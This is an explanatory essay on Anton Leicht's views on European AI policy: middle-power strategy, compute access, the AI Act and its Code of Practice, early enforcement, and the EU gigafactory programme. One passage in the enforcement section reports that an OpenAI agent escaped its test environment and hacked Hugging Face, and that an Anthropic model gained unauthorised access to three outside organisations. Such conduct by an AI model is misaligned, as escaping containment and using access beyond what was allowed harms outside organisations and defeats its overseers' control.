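# Anton Leicht on European AI policy: the AI Act, computing power and access to frontier models

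## Who Anton Leicht is and how he thinks Europe can compete

Anton Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he studies the political economy of artificial intelligence. He also writes a newsletter on AI politics, *Threading the Needle*. The Carnegie Endowment's biography, *Anton Leicht*, lists earlier jobs in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU. It also lists a master's degree from the London School of Economics and a doctoral dissertation, submitted at Bayreuth, on democratic oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). His work on geopolitics focuses on what countries that do not build advanced AI can do about it.

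A few terms recur in his answer. Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, which now come mainly from a few American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to make a model (training) and to run the finished model for its users (inference). Leicht uses "middle power" for a country or bloc that has real economic weight but does not build frontier AI. In his newsletter essay *The Awareness Gap*, he suggests the G20 without the United States and China as a rough proxy. The EU counts as a middle power.

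### Disruption without the gains

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Leicht said that most countries without frontier models should by default expect to face large risks from AI without capturing its benefits.

The asymmetry arises because AI's harms spread more easily than its benefits. In *The AI Divide* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, Leicht and his Carnegie colleague Sam Winter-Levy point out that criminals with AI tools, better-armed rivals and job losses reach a country whether or not it hosts a leading lab. The benefits depend on access, which foreigners control. By the article's count, the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the world's computing power and employ 70 per cent of the top machine-learning researchers. A country also cannot stockpile AI as it might gas, because every query to a frontier model runs live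 on somebody else's servers.

Lost tax revenue makes this worse, because European governments would have less money for welfare just as more people need it. When software replaces workers in America, the American government can at least tax the companies that sell the software. A European government loses the workers' income and payroll taxes and has much less power to tax a developer in California. Leicht guesses in the interview that a state loses half or more of its tax revenue on any activity that moves from human labour to capital and AI agents.

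He also expects governments to notice too late. *The Awareness Gap* bases this claim largely on one episode, the "diffusion framework", a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on importing advanced AI chips. The rule put EU members in different tiers, which endangered any joint European computing project. Leicht saw no serious public reaction from the affected capitals before the Trump administration rescinded the rule. Only the United Arab Emirates, which had money for chips and energy to run them, bargained hard. Public silence is a rough measure of awareness, since governments often argue about export rules in private, and Leicht offers little about what they did privately.

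His explanation for the slowness is more persuasive than the example. In this sort of decline, growth is a little lower and the gap with America a little wider each year, so no single month is alarming. The warnings also often come from the wrong people. European policymakers have said that visits from the heads of AI labs made them more suspicious, because they took the warnings for a sales pitch.

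### Why he expects the gap to widen

Winter-Levy and Leicht think late adopters of AI will find it harder to catch up than late adopters of earlier technologies, who could usually copy the leaders. Their first reason is financial. Compute lets a company train a better model, which attracts more users and brings in revenue to buy more compute. A European developer with fewer chips starts behind and falls further behind each time this cycle repeats.

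Labs also use their models to build the next ones. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that coding agents, which write and test software, already make up much of the leading labs' talent base. The lab with the best agents therefore builds its next model faster, and it doesn't have to share those agents. Anthropic already limits the use of its Fable model for frontier AI research. Leicht expects more such limits, since a company has little reason to sell its rivals a tool they could use to overtake it.

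Restrictions of this kind hurt fast-followers, developers that stay some months behind the frontier. A fast-follower could do all the same research independently and finish later, but that costs nearly as much as leading and leaves it with nothing exclusive to sell. It is cheaper to study what each new frontier model does well and infer where the leaders spent their effort. The follower may also "distil" the model, which means training its own system on the leading model's answers. Both methods depend on outsiders being able to use frontier models. If the labs keep their best models in-house, or Washington restricts them, the follower can no longer learn from them and falls behind on compute at the same time.

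A growing gap in AI models does not necessarily widen the gap in wealth. Leicht admits that a lead of a few months may matter little in manufacturing. If an American company's AI finds a better material slightly before a European rival's does, but any product takes 24 months to leave the factory, the delay makes little difference. He expects the lead to matter more as factories automate, because the leader would patent and build first, then feed test results back to its models while the follower is still designing. This seems the least certain step in his argument, because it depends on how quickly physical production can speed up, which he does not estimate.

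Tom Reed, who interviewed him, asked why this would be a catastrophe if Europeans could buy better and cheaper American products. Leicht largely conceded the economic point, agreeing that Europeans may well grow richer in absolute terms. But he fears the imbalance of power, because he thinks the United States could cut Europe off with much less harm to itself than anything Europe could threaten in return. Past some point of imbalance, he doubts that European countries would still be sovereign in a meaningful sense.

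### Adoption and bottlenecks

If Europe cannot build frontier models itself, Leicht advises it to use other people's quickly and well, and to own something that the makers of those models need. He wrote *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) with Dean Ball, an American policy writer who has advised the White House on AI. They argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in fitting frontier AI into their governments and economies, which a country can do without ever having trained a model.

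Adopting AI makes a country more productive, but it gives American suppliers no particular reason to keep supplying that country. Leicht looks to bottlenecks to provide that reason. These are scarce inputs or production steps that AI depends on and few countries control. The standard example is ASML, the Dutch company whose extreme ultraviolet lithography machines every advanced chip factory needs. Other upstream assets include high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment from Japan and South Korea.

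Winter-Levy and Leicht explain why training data may not be the same sort of asset as ASML's technology. Chipmakers continually need ASML's machines and expertise, but a developer who has bought or scraped a dataset doesn't need to go back to its owner. Data gives lasting leverage only if its owner keeps control and ties access to a lasting partnership. Leicht had already suggested in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in October 2025 that service economies might have to treat data as a strategic asset and not only as a matter of privacy.

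Other bottlenecks arise in turning a model's output into goods. If AI companies deliver the cancer cures they promise, someone will still have to test them and build the plants that make the medicine. Leicht's most developed example is a robot factory with a direct link to an American frontier model. The model proposes a way to make a component, the factory tries it, sensors record what happened, and the model revises its proposal. He thinks a factory that can do this may be almost as hard to build as the AI itself. It needs a modular production line, workers skilled enough to change the process at short notice, dense monitoring equipment, and data rules that allow it to send the results back to the developer. The owner of an outdated plant has much less to offer, perhaps only the patents and the buildings.

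By this reasoning, Germany is better placed than Britain. It has a skilled workforce, a large industrial base and a smaller service sector, which helps because AI agents threaten service work first. Tourism and crafts will survive too, but Leicht notes that tourism rarely exceeds a tenth of GDP even in countries famous for it. In his view, Germany mostly lacks ordinary economic reform, which he calls a well-understood but very hard problem.

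German policy already favours industrial uses of AI. In February 2026, Deutsche Telekom opened an "Industrial AI Cloud" in Munich, a data centre that Germany hopes will reduce its reliance on American computing providers, according to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026). Leicht, by contrast, wants German manufacturers to work more closely with the American labs, on terms that make the labs depend on them.

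### Flexible labour markets and foreign buyers

Fast adoption has an uncomfortable consequence for employment law. Leicht contrasts "augmented" firms, which divide tasks between people and AI agents, with "automated" firms, which use agents for almost everything and employ very few people. The two compete for the same customers. AI is excellent at some tasks and oddly poor at similar ones, so an augmented firm can stay competitive as long as it keeps moving its people to the tasks that agents do badly.

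Strict job protection prevents those moves. Staff stay in work that agents do better, and the firm loses business to automated rivals or to rivals in more flexible countries whose staff are augmented by AI. The layoffs then happen anyway, all at once. In Leicht's example, which uses invented figures, a country that freezes its labour market might hold unemployment at 5 per cent for another year or two, but the rate might then reach 15 per cent, and the unemployed could no longer easily move into more useful work.

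Leicht accepts that the losers will need compensation, but he admits that the usual tools fit badly. Wage guarantees worked tolerably for industrial workers in their fifties, but a frozen salary is no substitute for the career a 23-year-old programmer wants. He suggests subsidising junior jobs until the people in them have learned skills that agents lack. He would pay for this by raising corporate income tax rather than taxing AI use, which would slow the adoption that augmented firms need to survive. The plan assumes that AI will still have gaps in its abilities for people to fill. If agents end up doing every job, Leicht says he has no good answer for Europe or America.

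He is much less liberal about who may buy the factories. When Reed asked whether Germany should stop Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus from buying up German manufacturers, Leicht replied that governments should definitely screen such purchases. He argues that a family that thinks its firm is worth a few hundred million will gladly accept a few billion, and may give up an asset that would have been worth far more once AI could run it. Winter-Levy and Leicht note that Chinese investors have already bought European robotics and semiconductor firms.

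This is hard to reconcile with *The Awareness Gap*. Screening requires officials to recognise which plants will matter in an AI economy, but Leicht complains that these same officials underrate AI. A ministry that guesses wrong could block the only buyer willing to modernise a failing plant.

### Cheap models, and who keeps the profit

Leicht's argument is much less urgent if good AI becomes cheap and available to everybody, because Europe would then not need to pay whatever American companies ask. Some developers, many of them Chinese, already release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), Leicht's sharpest critic, wrote in November that these models had significantly narrowed the gap with Silicon Valley's best, and that users in Europe and the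 United States were adopting them widely.

Leicht had answered a version of this when Reed asked why open models would not improve at the same rate as closed ones. He sees no reason why a lag of about four months should last. Open developers kept up because they could see what the leaders were doing, and he expects the leaders' greater compute, their use of AI in their own research and their growing secrecy to stop the followers from keeping up. He added that a fast-follower would not help someone worried about the lead itself, since American firms would still have months of exclusive access to the most advanced models.

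The reply is a forecast, and the trend Caffarra describes has so far run the other way. *The AI Divide* is more careful, making the outcome depend on whether small differences in performance prove decisive and whether fast following stays possible. It also warns governments against committing themselves to a single path. Leicht's co-author Winter-Levy (2026) has remained cautious, working through four scenarios in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written with two other Carnegie researchers.

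Leicht used to be sceptical of industrial AI but has since shifted. In *Alliance Engine*, an essay from 2026, he grants that the idea has some merit, provided that American labs supply the models and European manufacturers supply the data and expertise. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, quotes the essay at length to attack it. By her account, Leicht wants governments to encourage joint ventures with subsidies and looser rules on industrial data, and he now concedes that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy". His position now depends more on the downstream bottlenecks than before, so it matters more who profits from them.

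Caffarra is sure that the Europeans will not be the ones who profit. She argues that profit goes to the side with the better alternatives, and a manufacturer whose plant runs on one lab's model and one cloud company's servers has none. The model would take in the manufacturer's trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins, and no contract would protect the manufacturer for long. She compares such manufacturers to the European businesses that built on American app stores and search engines expecting fair terms. By her account, Leicht answers that deep integration binds both sides, so neither can expropriate the other.

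Which of them is right depends on whether the lab keeps needing the factory, a distinction Leicht and Winter-Levy had already drawn between ASML and datasets. If the lab needs the factory to try out each new design, the owner can bargain much as ASML does. If the lab learns what it needs in a couple of years and can then rebuild the plant in America, the owner has in effect sold a dataset. Caffarra's point about open models also weakens her own case, because the better those models become, the more credibly a manufacturer can threaten to switch, as long as it has not designed its production line around a single supplier.

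## The AI Act, its code of practice and Europe's influence on AI safety

Leicht wants Europe to gain influence over American labs by owning things they need. The EU's AI Act instead relies on the large market Europe already has, where those labs want to sell. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems into risk tiers and attaches duties to each tier, a structure that *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) traces to Europe's product safety law. Frontier AI falls under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots.

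### What model makers have to do

Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it built the model and give other businesses the information they need to build on it. It must also adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

The Act places further duties on the makers of the most powerful models, which it treats as a "systemic risk", meaning that their failure or misuse could cause harm across the EU. It presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below that line, and a company above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. Makers of these models have to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the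 model from theft. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures only the computation used in training, and developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount.

These duties are broad, so the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to spell them out. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as helping companies comply while outside bodies write the technical standards. Companies don't have to sign, but those that don't must show in some other way that they meet their duties.

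The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to writing a framework that states in advance how much risk they will accept and what they will do if a model approaches that limit. They test each model for at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They report the results to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, and in many cases must bring in independent evaluators.

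OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, warns that the EU has made technology companies jointly responsible for their own regulation, which risks regulatory capture. The worry has some basis because each signatory writes its own framework and sets its own limits.

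### The first enforcement

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

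Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers in the EU, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty providers received requests. Some questions concerned safety, while others, about copyright and transparency, went especially to companies that had skipped the Office's informal talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

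The safety questions followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. So far, the only enforcement the Commission has made public is its questioning.

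Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and most duties begin when a company places a model on the market. The OpenAI agent was running in an internal test. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, calls this a structural gap in the law. It adds that American state laws have begun to cover development as well as release, although their main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI still notified the EU of the hack under the Act. It may have done so only out of caution. The gap will matter more if Leicht is right that labs will increasingly keep their best models in-house.

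### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has meanwhile loosened other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the EU has since adopted. Its largest effect is to delay by 16 months the core rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. According to the law firm Freshfields, national authorities also have until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI under supervision. The Commission had also wanted to exempt companies from registering systems they judge not to be high-risk, but negotiators dropped the exemption.

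The Omnibus left the frontier-model duties essentially unchanged, so people mainly worried about frontier AI lost little. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, found that the proposal changed timing and procedure but kept the risk tiers and the substance of their duties. The European Commission cited the Code of Practice as an example of clear, simple implementation. The AI Office received its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule, and the package also gives it a more structured supervisory role, according to iason's *Digital Omnibus AI Act* (2026).

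### Leicht's doubts about regulating from abroad

Leicht has written little about the Act, and his essays on governance do not discuss the Omnibus. His main comments are in one paragraph of *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, from January 2026. He thinks the Act as a whole is doing badly because it is unpopular, its enforcement keeps slipping, and it reflects what lawmakers believed about AI in 2023. But he thinks these weaknesses apply least to the rules on general-purpose models, and he calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool" for them.

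His objection is political. He expects the rules to hold only while they put little burden on the labs. Once a rule becomes a serious burden, a lab can ask the American administration to step in, and he doubts that Europe would then enforce it. He is also unsure how much the EU's transparency rules add to SB 53, a Californian law that already makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

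Defenders of the Act can point to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which changed how companies outside Europe handle personal data. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, because a company that must follow EU rules to sell there often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Leicht accepts that this happens, and argues that the Act regulates AI development in practice because no lab wants to build a separate model for Europe. But he thinks such laws work best the first time, when the subject is obscure enough for mid-level officials to settle quietly and companies build their routines around the rules before politicians object. AI is no longer obscure, and the US government now watches closely who regulates American technology companies.

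In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025), Leicht uses the Act's history to illustrate what he expects to happen to any AI treaty that takes years to negotiate. The Act began as technical legislation about consumer products. When AI became a mainstream political subject, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers, reopened the compromises and nearly prevented the law from passing.

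He also thinks the attempt does damage. American safety advocates now have to defend themselves against the accusation that they want to import European-style regulation. In Europe, the same movement asks governments to use their limited leverage over Washington for something that benefits the whole world. Leicht complains that some advocates have been reluctant to support European data centres and models because these might add another competitor to the AI race. That reluctance does not help them persuade governments worried about falling behind.

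He wants these advocates to work on national problems instead, beginning with defence against criminals who use AI. He thinks the EU cannot regulate the models, so he expects a frightened EU would have to pay for protection, for which European rearmament offers both money and a political opening. He also wants safety researchers to help governments with economic strategy, since countries in decline might start conflicts or cut off chip supplies in desperation.

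Leicht says the two programmes compete, because the movement has few people and its support for regulation damages its credibility on everything else. That may be true of a small advocacy group, but it is less convincing as advice to the EU, which can both fund cyberdefence and keep a few dozen people at the AI Office.

### Treaties, summits and pauses

Leicht expects international AI rules to come only after something has gone wrong. He compares AI with the naval arms race after the First World War. Treaties did not stop that race until 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and America had little need of more ships. The American government sees no similar reason to limit its AI companies today, and verification would require both America and China to reveal secrets about their models. He therefore expects narrow, hurried agreements after a cyberattack, an engineered disease or a costly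 arms race. In the meantime, he wants researchers to draft short proposals that leaders could adopt separately at a crisis meeting.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly concludes that substantial governance may emerge only when the harm from inaction outweighs the burden of coordination. Both accounts understate how useful an existing law can be in a crisis. The Commission gained its powers over frontier models within weeks of the Hugging Face hack only because the EU had passed the Act two years earlier.

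Leicht has similarly low expectations of the AI summits that governments have held since 2023. In *What AI Summits Are For*, written before the Delhi summit of February 2026, he predicted that the summit would produce no international governance. He thought delegates could make better use of it by comparing national strategies and negotiating the import of AI systems.

Leicht's arguments against a pause in AI development respond mainly to American politics. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who fear catastrophe should oppose it. He reasons that democracies now control most of the AI supply chain, several private companies compete at the frontier, and the need for huge data centres makes developers easy to track. If America alone stopped,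 the chips, money and talent would eventually gather elsewhere, perhaps under worse conditions. An international treaty could prevent that, but he expects politicians to pass the easy domestic ban before an election and leave the treaty for later.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Leicht treats a pause as a random pick from a fixed set of possible futures, and assumes that the present one is better than average. This is a fair description, since he writes that he does not want to reshuffle the deck. But his fear about the missing treaty does not depend on that assumption and is harder to answer.

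Leicht told 80,000 Hours that even a slowdown binding America and China equally would affect them unequally. America leads in frontier models, while China is concentrating on using AI widely and making its own chips, which it could continue to do during a slowdown. America would therefore also want limits on Chinese chipmaking, which inspectors would struggle to verify. He thinks a ban on superintelligence is too vague to enforce, because a developer could build a dangerous system, leave it bad at some trivial task such as colouring in, and say that it was not superintelligent.

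Leicht is "sympathetic" to a ban on closed loops in which AI systems improve themselves inside a lab with little human involvement. Governments would struggle to see what such systems were becoming, and current evaluation methods could not keep up. He admits that Washington would resist a ban, because such a loop might turn America's lead of a few months into a decisive one. Europe could do little about these loops through the Act, since they would run on unreleased models.

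Leicht's own programme for released models is close to what the Code already contains. He wants transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers first, then independent auditors, and only then targeted rules for whatever problems the auditors find. The Code provides for safety reports and outside evaluation, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. But he disputes that Europe could impose much more than this on unwilling American companies.

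### Does the market still give Brussels power?

Three researchers at the Center for the Study of Democracy, a Bulgarian think tank, argue the opposite in EUalive's *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*. They concede that Europe builds almost no frontier models, counting two notable European models in 2025 against 50 American and 30 Chinese ones. But they call the single market and its rules Europe's main means of influencing models built elsewhere. They also think citizens will accept AI in hospitals, courts and banks more readily if they trust that somebody enforces their rights.

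The first months of enforcement give only weak support to either side. The AI Office has demanded information from the leading labs and threatened further action, which is more than a reader of Leicht's essay might have expected. However, he predicted that enforcement would fail when it became burdensome, and answering questions is a small burden for OpenAI. A large fine or an order to delay a release, followed by American threats of retaliation, would test his prediction.

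A recall would also hurt Europeans. If hospitals and manufacturers have built their work around an American model, as Leicht advises them to do, the Commission cannot withdraw it without disrupting them. The threat of a recall therefore becomes less credible as Europe adopts more AI, unless users can switch to another model. A fine would not cause this disruption, so it is probably the more credible threat.

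### Do the rules hold Europe back?

Many European companies think the Act harms them more than it helps anyone else. The European AI Forum (2025) says that EU rules on transparency, data and cybersecurity burden European AI firms and hold them back. The industry lobby DIGITALEUROPE complained in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that companies faced deadlines before the standards and guidance existed. It has a point about the timing, since Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also found that standards were progressing slowly and that many countries were late in setting up enforcement authorities.

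Evidence about the Act's effect on competitiveness is weaker. An opinion article for the FII Institute cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms, in which nearly 60 per cent of developers in the EU and Britain reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply. About 60 per cent reported delays in getting frontier models. If these figures are right, the rules slow the adoption that Leicht thinks Europe most needs. But the figures are self-reported, and they combine the EU with Britain, which has not adopted the Act. The article also blames EU digital law more broadly, so the figures cannot isolate the Act's effect.

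An article in EUalive warns that loosening the rules will reduce trust in Europe without making it competitive. It proposes using the 16-month delay to hire regulators, finish the standards and train auditors. If simplification becomes "quiet deregulation", it argues, Europe will have neither frontier models nor public trust. The point about frontier models seems right, because delaying rules for recruitment software will not give any European lab more chips. The loss of trust is harder to judge so soon after the delay, and trust might have suffered more if an unprepared regulator had enforced unfinished standards.

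### The debate among EU leaders in autumn 2026

European politicians have recently promised more than the AI Office has done so far. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, set out a vision of Europe shaping the AI race. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions. The sceptics argued, as Leicht does, that most leading developers are outside Europe.

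Others want stronger law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed this with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who wants new rules on who pays when AI causes harm. The Commission had withdrawn an earlier proposal for an AI liability directive. Liability rules might help an enforcement unit of 36 people, because victims and their lawyers would do part of the enforcement. They could also cover harm done during testing, when it is least certain that the Act applies. But a European court would still have to make an American company pay, so liability rules would not remove the political problem that worries Leicht.

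In November EU leaders met in Dublin with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who now warns about its dangers. They discussed how to build a European AI industry while developing the technology responsibly (Euronews, *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry*, 2026). Leicht would welcome the attention to industry, since he thinks Europe can regain influence over how others develop AI only if it is economically strong. The AI Office already has to decide what to do with the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it cannot wait for Europe to gain that strength.

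## The AI gigafactories and what their computing power is for

Europe is also trying to become less dependent on American AI by building large data centres. In April 2025 the Commission proposed a network of "AI gigafactories", which private companies would build and run with public support. *Built for Purpose* (Sieker 2025), a study from the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes the original plan as five sites, each with the computing power of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard unit for comparing data centres. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital costs. The Commission wanted Europeans to train and run frontier models there. The EU already had a programme of 19 "AI factories" for researchers and small firms, each about a quarter the size of a planned gigafactory or less.

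### The plan, the money and the delays

The first call for ideas drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. On 16 January 2026, an EU regulation gave the programme its legal basis. It extended the mandate of EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, to cover gigafactories. When EuroHPC opened the formal tender on 30 July, the plan had grown to as many as seven sites. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four medium-sized sites of at least 75,000 chips each and three large ones of at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in all.

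These numbers measure performance, because EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) count capacity in H100-equivalents. The specifications favour bidders who install the newest chips, each of which counts as more than one H100, so a large gigafactory could contain far fewer than 100,000 physical chips. For comparison, Europe's most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

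The EU and its member states are offering up to €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors. They promise to buy computing time once a site is running, not to pay for its construction, so the builders must raise the money first but can show lenders some guaranteed revenue. The EU can commit at most 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match its share, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. If the EU commits the maximum and the states just match it, together they cover about a third of that cost.

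Most of the public money is still uncertain. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget. The other €4 billion of its share depends on the budget for the years after 2027, which governments have not yet agreed on.

EuroHPC has also moved the tender's deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that EuroHPC did so after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because three weeks remained and companies often submit large bids at the last minute.

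The later extensions suggest that some governments and bidders were not ready. On 5 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for one of the tender's two parts to 4 February 2027. Member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and commit funds, according to its notice on the page *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the other part now closes on 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare.

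The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and construction would start that year. EuroHPC expects the sites to begin operating within 18 months of selection, or around the second half of 2028, according to its press release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

The groups preparing bids are still changing. Spain's group brings together the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing. In November, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. In Germany, Vodafone and the web-hosting company Ionos have left a consortium led by the builder Hochtief, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen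 Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026).

### Leicht's four targets

Leicht had doubts about such projects well before the tender opened. In *Datacenter Delusions*, an essay from mid-2025, he complained that middle powers were buying chips without deciding what to do with them. He described four sensible domestic targets and argued that each needs a different kind of project.

The most modest target is specialised inference, which means running particular AI systems domestically. A government might want this for systems that handle secrets, or for those that manage a power grid, where even a short interruption would be dangerous. Some factory machines also need answers faster than a distant server can send them. A government with this target should first estimate how much of this inference its economy will need, then build data centres that can withstand espionage and sabotage.

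A country could instead try to run all its inference at home, so that a foreign supplier could no longer switch off the country's AI services overnight. But computing costs more in most advanced economies than in the Gulf, so a government would have to subsidise domestic services or oblige customers to use them. It would also struggle to judge how much capacity to build, since future models may need much more or much less compute per answer. Security needs would also depend on the model, since an American lab would want strong protection against theft before it let its best model run in a European data centre, while an open model would need less. Leicht considers the gain in independence marginal, because the country would still have to import new chips and new models.

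Narrow training means making specialised models, such as models for the armed forces or models trained on manufacturers' confidential data. It may require only a small number of the newest chips, whereas older or cheaper chips can handle much of inference. A country might want the capacity for narrow training even if it imports most of its other models.

Leicht thought buying as many chips as possible made sense only if the goal was to train frontier models. Frontier training also requires some of the best researchers in the world, and he noted that nearly all the well-funded attempts to catch up with the leaders had failed, with the possible exception of xAI. A government that wants to try should be able to explain why it would do better. Leicht did not think middle powers were seriously trying to explain this, so he doubted that frontier training was their real aim.

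### Selling compute abroad

Beyond these targets, a country could build more computing power than it needs and become what Leicht calls an "AI oil power". It could earn money by renting out chips and, with a large enough market share, push up prices by holding back supply. It could sell to countries that notice too late that they need compute, much as Qatar sold gas to Germany after Russia attacked Ukraine. In a serious conflict between America and China, it could threaten to change sides.

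As a rough benchmark, Leicht notes that a major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5 per cent of world production. He thought the United Arab Emirates might reach a similar share of the world's compute, after the American government agreed in May 2025 to let the Emirati company G42 buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. In his best case, the Emirates would have computing power equal to about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2026, perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply, and up to 20 million in the 2030s.

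The five gigafactories in the original plan would have had about 500,000 H100-equivalents in total, a quarter of that best case. The seven now planned would have at least 600,000, still less than a third, and would open about two years later.

Leicht also predicted that the gigafactories and France's own building programme would together make up perhaps 2 per cent of world computing power when they came online in early 2027. This fits his other numbers. If 2 million H100-equivalents are 5 to 10 per cent of the total, the world has 20 to 40 million, and 500,000 are 1.25 to 2.5 per cent. But he was too optimistic about the date, and the rest of the world keeps adding computing power. If the total doubles before the gigafactories open, their planned minimum of 600,000 will be only 0.75 to 1.5 per cent of it.

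It is harder to say how much compute Europe has now. Winter-Levy and Leicht write that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of compute, which leaves at most 10 per cent for everyone else, including the Gulf. Sieker cites an estimate that American and Chinese companies operate 95 per cent of commercially available AI compute. That estimate is based on the operator's nationality, so an American company's data centre in Ireland counts as American. Neither figure can be compared directly with Leicht's 2 per cent, which covers only the planned projects.

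The programme looks much bigger when compared with the EU's own facilities. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the seven sites would more than double the capacity of the EU's network of 19 AI factories. The added capacity may well be useful to European researchers, but it won't give Europe any influence over the world price of compute.

### Why a general-purpose site may be a bad investment

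Leicht thinks a government should decide what its computing power is for before building it, because the choice of chips, buildings and security depends on the purpose. Chips may be useful for almost anything, but a project without a purpose ends up in what he calls "No Man's Land", where its capacity is too small or too insecure for any national goal and its owner has to rent it out in small batches.

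This is a poor business for a European operator. Rental prices for AI chips have been volatile and at times very low, and the better contracts go to suppliers who can promise large, steady capacity for years. European sites would have to compete with bigger ones in America and the Gulf that pay less for energy, while their own chips aged. Leicht expects political support for the rest to collapse if the first sites can't find customers. Most of the projects he looked at were planning between 100,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, with few arrangements for security and no serious estimates of demand.

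The gigafactories' official purpose is sovereignty. EuroHPC JU wants them to provide "world-class sovereign AI computing infrastructure" for European researchers, authorities and companies. An EU-controlled company must lead each project, and the operators must keep data from a site's core activities inside the EU and out of reach of foreign courts and security services. These requirements meet part of Leicht's complaint about security and would suit a hospital or ministry that needs specialised inference.

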